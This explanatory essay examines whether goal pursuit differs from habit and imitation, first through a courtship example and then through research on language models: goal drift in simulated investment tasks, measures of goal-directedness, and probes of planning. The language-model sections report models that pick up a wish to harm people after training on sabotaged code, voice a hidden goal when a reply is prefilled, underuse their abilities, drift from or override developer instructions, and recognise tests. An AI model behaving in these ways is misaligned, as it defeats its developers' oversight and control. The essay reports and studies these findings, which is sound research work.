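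The first change is outcome devaluation. Suppose Emil decides he no longer wants a future with Rosa because she wants six children and he wants none. If he doesn't buy her the next bunch of flowers, his wish for a relationship was probably controlling the gifts. If he buys them anyway and remembers his decision only at the rehearsal, habit is more plausible. It would help to know whether he still gives his grandmother flowers on Sundays, because if he has stopped that too, he may simply have lost interest in buying flowers.

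The second change leaves Emil's wishes as they were but breaks the connection between courting Rosa and a life with her. Suppose she gets engaged to somebody else. If he goes on courting her, he may be acting out of habit, but he may also doubt that the engagement will last. Say we expect three in ten people who want a shared life to continue, and five in ten who act out of habit. His persistence would then favour habit by less than two to one.

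Stopping isn't decisive either, because most people have learned not to court someone who is engaged, so a man who only followed custom would stop too. News that no custom covers would be more informative. If Rosa told him in private that she had decided to live alone for good, his friends wouldn't know, and he would have no obvious rule to follow. He should then stop courting her if he believes her and wants a shared life, but he has no reason to stop yet if he wants his friends to admire his devotion.

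The gifts separate the explanations better. Suppose Rosa tells Emil that flowers give her headaches. If he turns up with chocolates, he may have thought about what she would like or just picked the next customary gift. But suppose he remembers her complaining about the dim light on her music stand and makes her a lamp that clips onto it. If nobody he knows has ever courted anyone with a lamp, copying a known gift doesn't explain his choice. The lamp also meets a need of Rosa's, which an unusual present chosen at random would rarely do.

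Unlike the jays that hadn't seen their partners eat, Emil can also learn from Rosa's reaction. If she never uses the lamp, he should change his approach again. Wanting to please her would explain these changes, but it isn't the same as wanting a life with her, since a kind friend might make the lamp too.

Then Rosa leaves the choir, and Emil can see her only at the beekeeping class she has joined in another town. If he enrols, he has found a new way to see her, which is good evidence that he wants her company, provided he wasn't already interested in bees. We would learn more if Rosa later left the class. If he then leaves too, he probably took up beekeeping only to see her, but if he stays, he may have come to like it. If he never enrols, he may lack the money or be afraid of stings, so we can conclude little from his giving up until we know how hard it would be for him to attend.

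The weak form of Schmied's claim is hard to test because Emil, like almost everyone, has heard love stories since childhood, and we can't undo that. Nobody could bring up children without such stories to see whether they later make plans to find a partner. Evidence from animals doesn't settle it either, because a jay that feeds his partner for weeks isn't necessarily planning weeks ahead. We can test only whether a love story controls what Emil does now. If it does, he should struggle when it gives him no next step, as with the lamp and the bees. If he regularly finds steps of his own that bring him closer to Rosa, the story doesn't explain how he pursues his goal, even if it gave him that goal.

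To see how far ahead Emil looks, we would have to change something distant while leaving his Fridays as pleasant as before. Suppose Rosa mentions that she will move to Chile in three years, and Emil has to stay to look after his parents. If he is courting her for a shared life, he should act differently now, perhaps by asking whether she would consider staying, finding out whether his brother could help, or starting to withdraw. If he carries on exactly as before, his goal may be the pleasure of the walks home, which is much nearer than the goal he claims.

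We would need to see several of these changes, and know what Emil believed each time, before we could be confident. He should tell someone beforehand what he hopes for and what would make him give up, because after a rejection he may change his story to protect his pride. Even then, he may want both Rosa and his friends' approval, and as long as the same acts serve both goals, watching him won't show how much each matters to him. Seeing what he does when his friends can't find out would help to separate the two.

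But most courtships don't supply such tests. Suppose that Rosa loves the flowers, no rival turns up, she never leaves the choir, and after two years she and Emil marry. He may have bought the flowers every Friday with their life together in mind, or just out of habit. If nothing ever got in his way, his behaviour would have been the same in either case.

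## Language models trained by imitation

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, so we know that its behaviour began as imitation. We can only guess how much of a person's behaviour began that way, which is one reason Schmied's claim about long-term plans is so hard to test.

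People often ask whether a language model really pursues goals or "just predicts the next word", assuming that human goal pursuit is something quite different. Jim's drive on autopilot makes that difference less obvious, because even his planning on other days might be a routine that certain situations trigger.

### Prediction and reward

During *pre-training*, the program sees the beginning of a text and gives each possible next word a probability. If $x_t$ is the word that actually comes at position *t*, training adjusts the program to increase

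$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

To predict text well, a language model has to do more than remember phrases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which is hard to continue correctly without knowing how to multiply. They also describe a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants.

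The text is fixed during pre-training, so predicting one word badly can't improve a later prediction. *Post-training* can change this, because the program now writes whole answers and developers make the ones they prefer more probable. If an answer *y* receives a reward *R*(*y*), training increases the average reward, 𝔼[*R*(*y*)]. An early word can therefore become more probable because of what it leads to, much as cooking jam gained value for Hanna because it led to a sale.

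Suppose one programmer in 100 solves a certain problem at the first attempt. A language model that imitated programmers perfectly would also succeed once in 100 attempts. If training with rewards then raises its success rate to 90 in 100, imitation alone no longer explains how often it succeeds, even if each solution looks like something a person might have written. But rats also form habits when trained with rewards, so reward training alone doesn't show that a goal controls what the model does.

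It is also unclear how much post-training adds to a model's abilities. Marks and colleagues mention a study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out abilities the models already have. But in another study, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

### A character, a routine or neither

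Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, compare a language model to an author. During pre-training the model learns to write many characters, and post-training shapes one of them, the Assistant. In this comparison, any goal the Assistant pursues belongs to that character.

This account explains why a model trained to put security flaws into code that users ask for also starts to express a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training changes what sort of character the model writes. The same training doesn't have this broad effect when the users' requests explicitly ask for flawed code.

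The account is compatible with goal pursuit, because the Assistant's origin in imitation doesn't settle what controls its behaviour now.

Another view is that planning is itself a learned routine. A model may recognise the point in a task where the next step of a plan belongs and write that step, and people may do the same. This could explain why planning starts and why it stops when the situation changes. But if the model chooses the step because of where it leads, it is pursuing a goal while it plans. The view is more useful as a warning that a model which plans in one conversation may not have the same goal in the next.

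Reward training might also produce goals that belong to no character. It has taught programs to play chess and Go better than any person without showing them any human games. Marks and colleagues imagine developers rewarding a language model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted to hold it. If nothing in the model represented the user's attention as an outcome, holding that attention would be an as-if goal.

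Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. They think far more reward training could make a model more likely to have goals outside any character. However, they didn't notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

If a model imitated people, we might expect it to choose goals as people do. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of six potions had a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients, and players chose which one to attempt. People gradually explored and learned, and they differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either kept brewing a potion whose recipe they had found or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same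 model were much alike. Telling two of the models to answer like the students in the original experiment helped only a little.

This counts against the idea that a model behaves like a person picked at random from its training text. It is weaker evidence against the persona account, because the Assistant, unlike a student curious about potions, may think the task is to succeed as often as possible. Repeating a known recipe is a good way to do that.

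### The coin that lands on heads

Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model seems to look ahead. They wrote a user message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

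They repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin. The model still favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, while the version with only pre-training typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. Neither "heads" nor "tails" is objectionable in itself, so the difference must depend on the task that would follow.

The model could produce this result without wanting the dice task. Post-training may have taught it to predict conversations that go the way the Assistant would like, in which case it would favour heads just by predicting text. We could test this by putting the same coin toss in a novel, where the Assistant wouldn't have to do either task. If the model still favoured heads as strongly, a preference about its own work would be a poor explanation.

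### Unused abilities

A model that fails at a task may lack the skill rather than the goal, like the driver with the trailer. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring the skills on their own first. They define a model's goal-directedness on a task as

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choice}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of random choice}}.$$

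In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. The researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block, and used its errors to simulate the towers it could have built. Suppose that random choice gives a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of its measuring skill would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

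Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it proceeded with one measurement of each and built a worse tower than it could have. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", though still not as well as its abilities allowed.

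These models may have pursued the tallest tower only weakly, or traded it off against something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Comparing a model's performance with its own abilities is still better than judging it by success alone. But a full score wouldn't rule out habit, since a model that always measures everything ten times could also get one. The weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating a measurement, which would look like persistence in a simple count.

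### Copying its own past

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested whether models keep to a goal over a long task. Four models managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of reducing carbon emissions. They had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to reducing emissions and sell their high-emission shares.

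After a longer profit phase, the models generally strayed further from the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost perfectly on course even after 64 rounds, unless the researchers also sent it messages urging it to pursue profit. It then kept many of the old shares, though it still bought the right new ones. To find out what caused the drift, the researchers changed one thing at a time:

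| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An equally long but meaningless message replaces the profit phase | Drift is much smaller in nearly all cases |
| Random text replaces the model's own replies in the profit phase | Drift grows with the number of such replies |
| The model loses the record of the profit phase but keeps the shares | Drift no longer grows with the length of the phase |

Arike and colleagues conclude that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. They call the experiment with random text only suggestive, because most of the correlations between its results and the original drift weren't statistically significant. Under that experiment's scoring, a model also counts as drifting if it just answers with more nonsense, which is little evidence about whether it was pursuing profit. The result when the model lost its record is better evidence, because the model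 faced the same shares and instructions and lacked only the example of its earlier behavior.

For a language model in the middle of a task, habit and imitation are hard to tell apart. Its past actions reach it as text, in the same form as anyone else's, so when it repeats itself it is also copying a demonstrator. A rat's habit doesn't depend on a written record, so it would survive a test that removed the record.

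In 2022, Shah and colleagues described an agent that earned points in a simulated world by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a demonstrator that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points. The agent could navigate the world, but it used that skill to follow others rather than to visit the spheres in the right order.

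Newer language models can make a similar mistake. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave models the goal of maximising profit and sent them messages urging them to care about the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, barely drifted over 30 rounds. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

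The result depends on the task. When the models had to sort patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered well after taking over. Some of the drift in the investment task also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only after the researchers stated explicitly that its budget included shares the fund already held. Before that, it may have had the right goal but a false belief about what it was allowed to sell. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

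### When the goal changes

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues used a procedure similar to outcome devaluation. Each model pursued profit for 15 rounds. The researchers then changed the goal in its original instructions to reducing emissions, but left the record of its earlier choices in place. Models from the GPT and Gemini families reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude that reasons before it acts usually switched.

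The models that switched weren't just continuing their earlier pattern. Those that didn't switch are harder to interpret, because they may not have noticed that their instructions had changed, or may have taken their own record as better evidence of what to do. They also received messages in favour of profit. Adams and Dickinson checked that their rats no longer wanted the food, and experimenters could make a similar check by asking each model what its goal is. Unlike with rats, they could ask a copy at the same point in the task, so that answering can't affect the original's choices.

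Shah considers an assistant that pursues a goal because he does, and switches to another when he does. He says that it seems directed at whatever he wants, not at the first goal. An assistant that had only learned to copy what he did while he pursued the first goal would probably carry on with that goal after he switched, unless it had also learned to copy whatever made him change his mind.

Suppose Sofia always books the cheapest flight, then tells her assistant she would rather arrive rested. An assistant that copied her past choices would keep sorting flights by price, while one that followed her aims would look for a better departure time. If a night ferry opened on the route, the second assistant might ask whether she would consider it, even though she had never taken one. Shah thinks this kind of assistant is less goal-directed in the sense that worries him, because it wouldn't seek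 money or power for a goal of its own. It can still pursue a goal, as Leo did when he looked for a house by the sea because of Mara.

We also have to know whose goal the model is following. When Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the developer's instructions and the opposite goal in a message from the user, the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always followed the user. These models failed when judged by the developer's goal, but they may have been pursuing the user's goal very well.

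### Text that contains nearly everything

Removing the example to copy rarely rules out imitation in a fully trained language model, because its training text covers nearly everything. If it suggests standing forks in the flowerpots, as Priya did, the idea may have come from a gardening forum. Its training text probably also describes devaluation experiments with rats and levers, so it may have learned how a goal-directed animal is supposed to behave. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that a model had identified the situation as a possible test.

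A model's statements about its goals are weak evidence for the same reason. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model filled in that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded it. But when Arike and colleagues asked their models to state their goals at the end of the investment task, the answers largely matched what the models had done. A stated goal is therefore worth testing against the model's behaviour, but it isn't enough on its own.

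Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using randomly generated tasks. A model's training text includes advice about mazes, but it is very unlikely to include the route through a maze that a computer has just generated. Solving that maze then shows that the model didn't copy the whole route, though it may have combined patterns it learned elsewhere.

Researchers can also choose the text a new model is trained on. In a study that Marks and colleagues mention, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Researchers could leave out every story in which somebody plans for the distant future, then reward the model on long tasks and see whether it learns to plan. The result would show whether planning can develop without examples in at least one kind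 of learner, though it wouldn't show how children learn.

### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine and alter what happens inside a language model as it writes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude writes rhyming verse. They found that before starting a line, Claude represented a possible rhyme word to end it. When they altered this representation, Claude wrote a different line leading to a different ending, so the representation was helping to determine the words that came before the rhyme.

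This result refutes the idea that a program trained to predict the next word can't look any further ahead. But the model looked ahead by only one line, and the experiment didn't test how strongly the model was pursuing the rhyme as a goal. We could test that by telling the model halfway through that the poem no longer has to rhyme, then checking whether the planned word loses its influence.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with behavioural tests. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through mazes towards a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.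 The researchers suspect that it associates keys with progress because of how games work. The model was good at reaching the square, but something like a habit also led it to make wrong moves.

They then trained separate programs, called probes, to read the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. These maps had roughly 70–75% of squares correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the model's map. Many of its mistakes may therefore have come from false beliefs about the maze rather than a missing goal. But some wrong moves would fit a wrong map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

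Another probe was used to predict the model's next moves before it made any. The probe got the first move right 66% of the time using activity from just after the model had reasoned about the maze, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activity from before the reasoning worked better for longer sequences, and the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though, because a probe can do better by learning which sequences are common, for example if the model often moves to the right several times in a row.

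A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the start or the target was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only when they did this at the description of the maze or just before the model gave its move. Replacing the activity for the whole description in every layer is much like showing the model a different maze, so it doesn't isolate a plan or a goal.

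A more convincing experiment would change only the model's representation of its target square, not its map. If the model then took a sensible route to the new target through mazes it had never seen, including when a wall appeared in its way, we would have good evidence that this representation controlled its moves.
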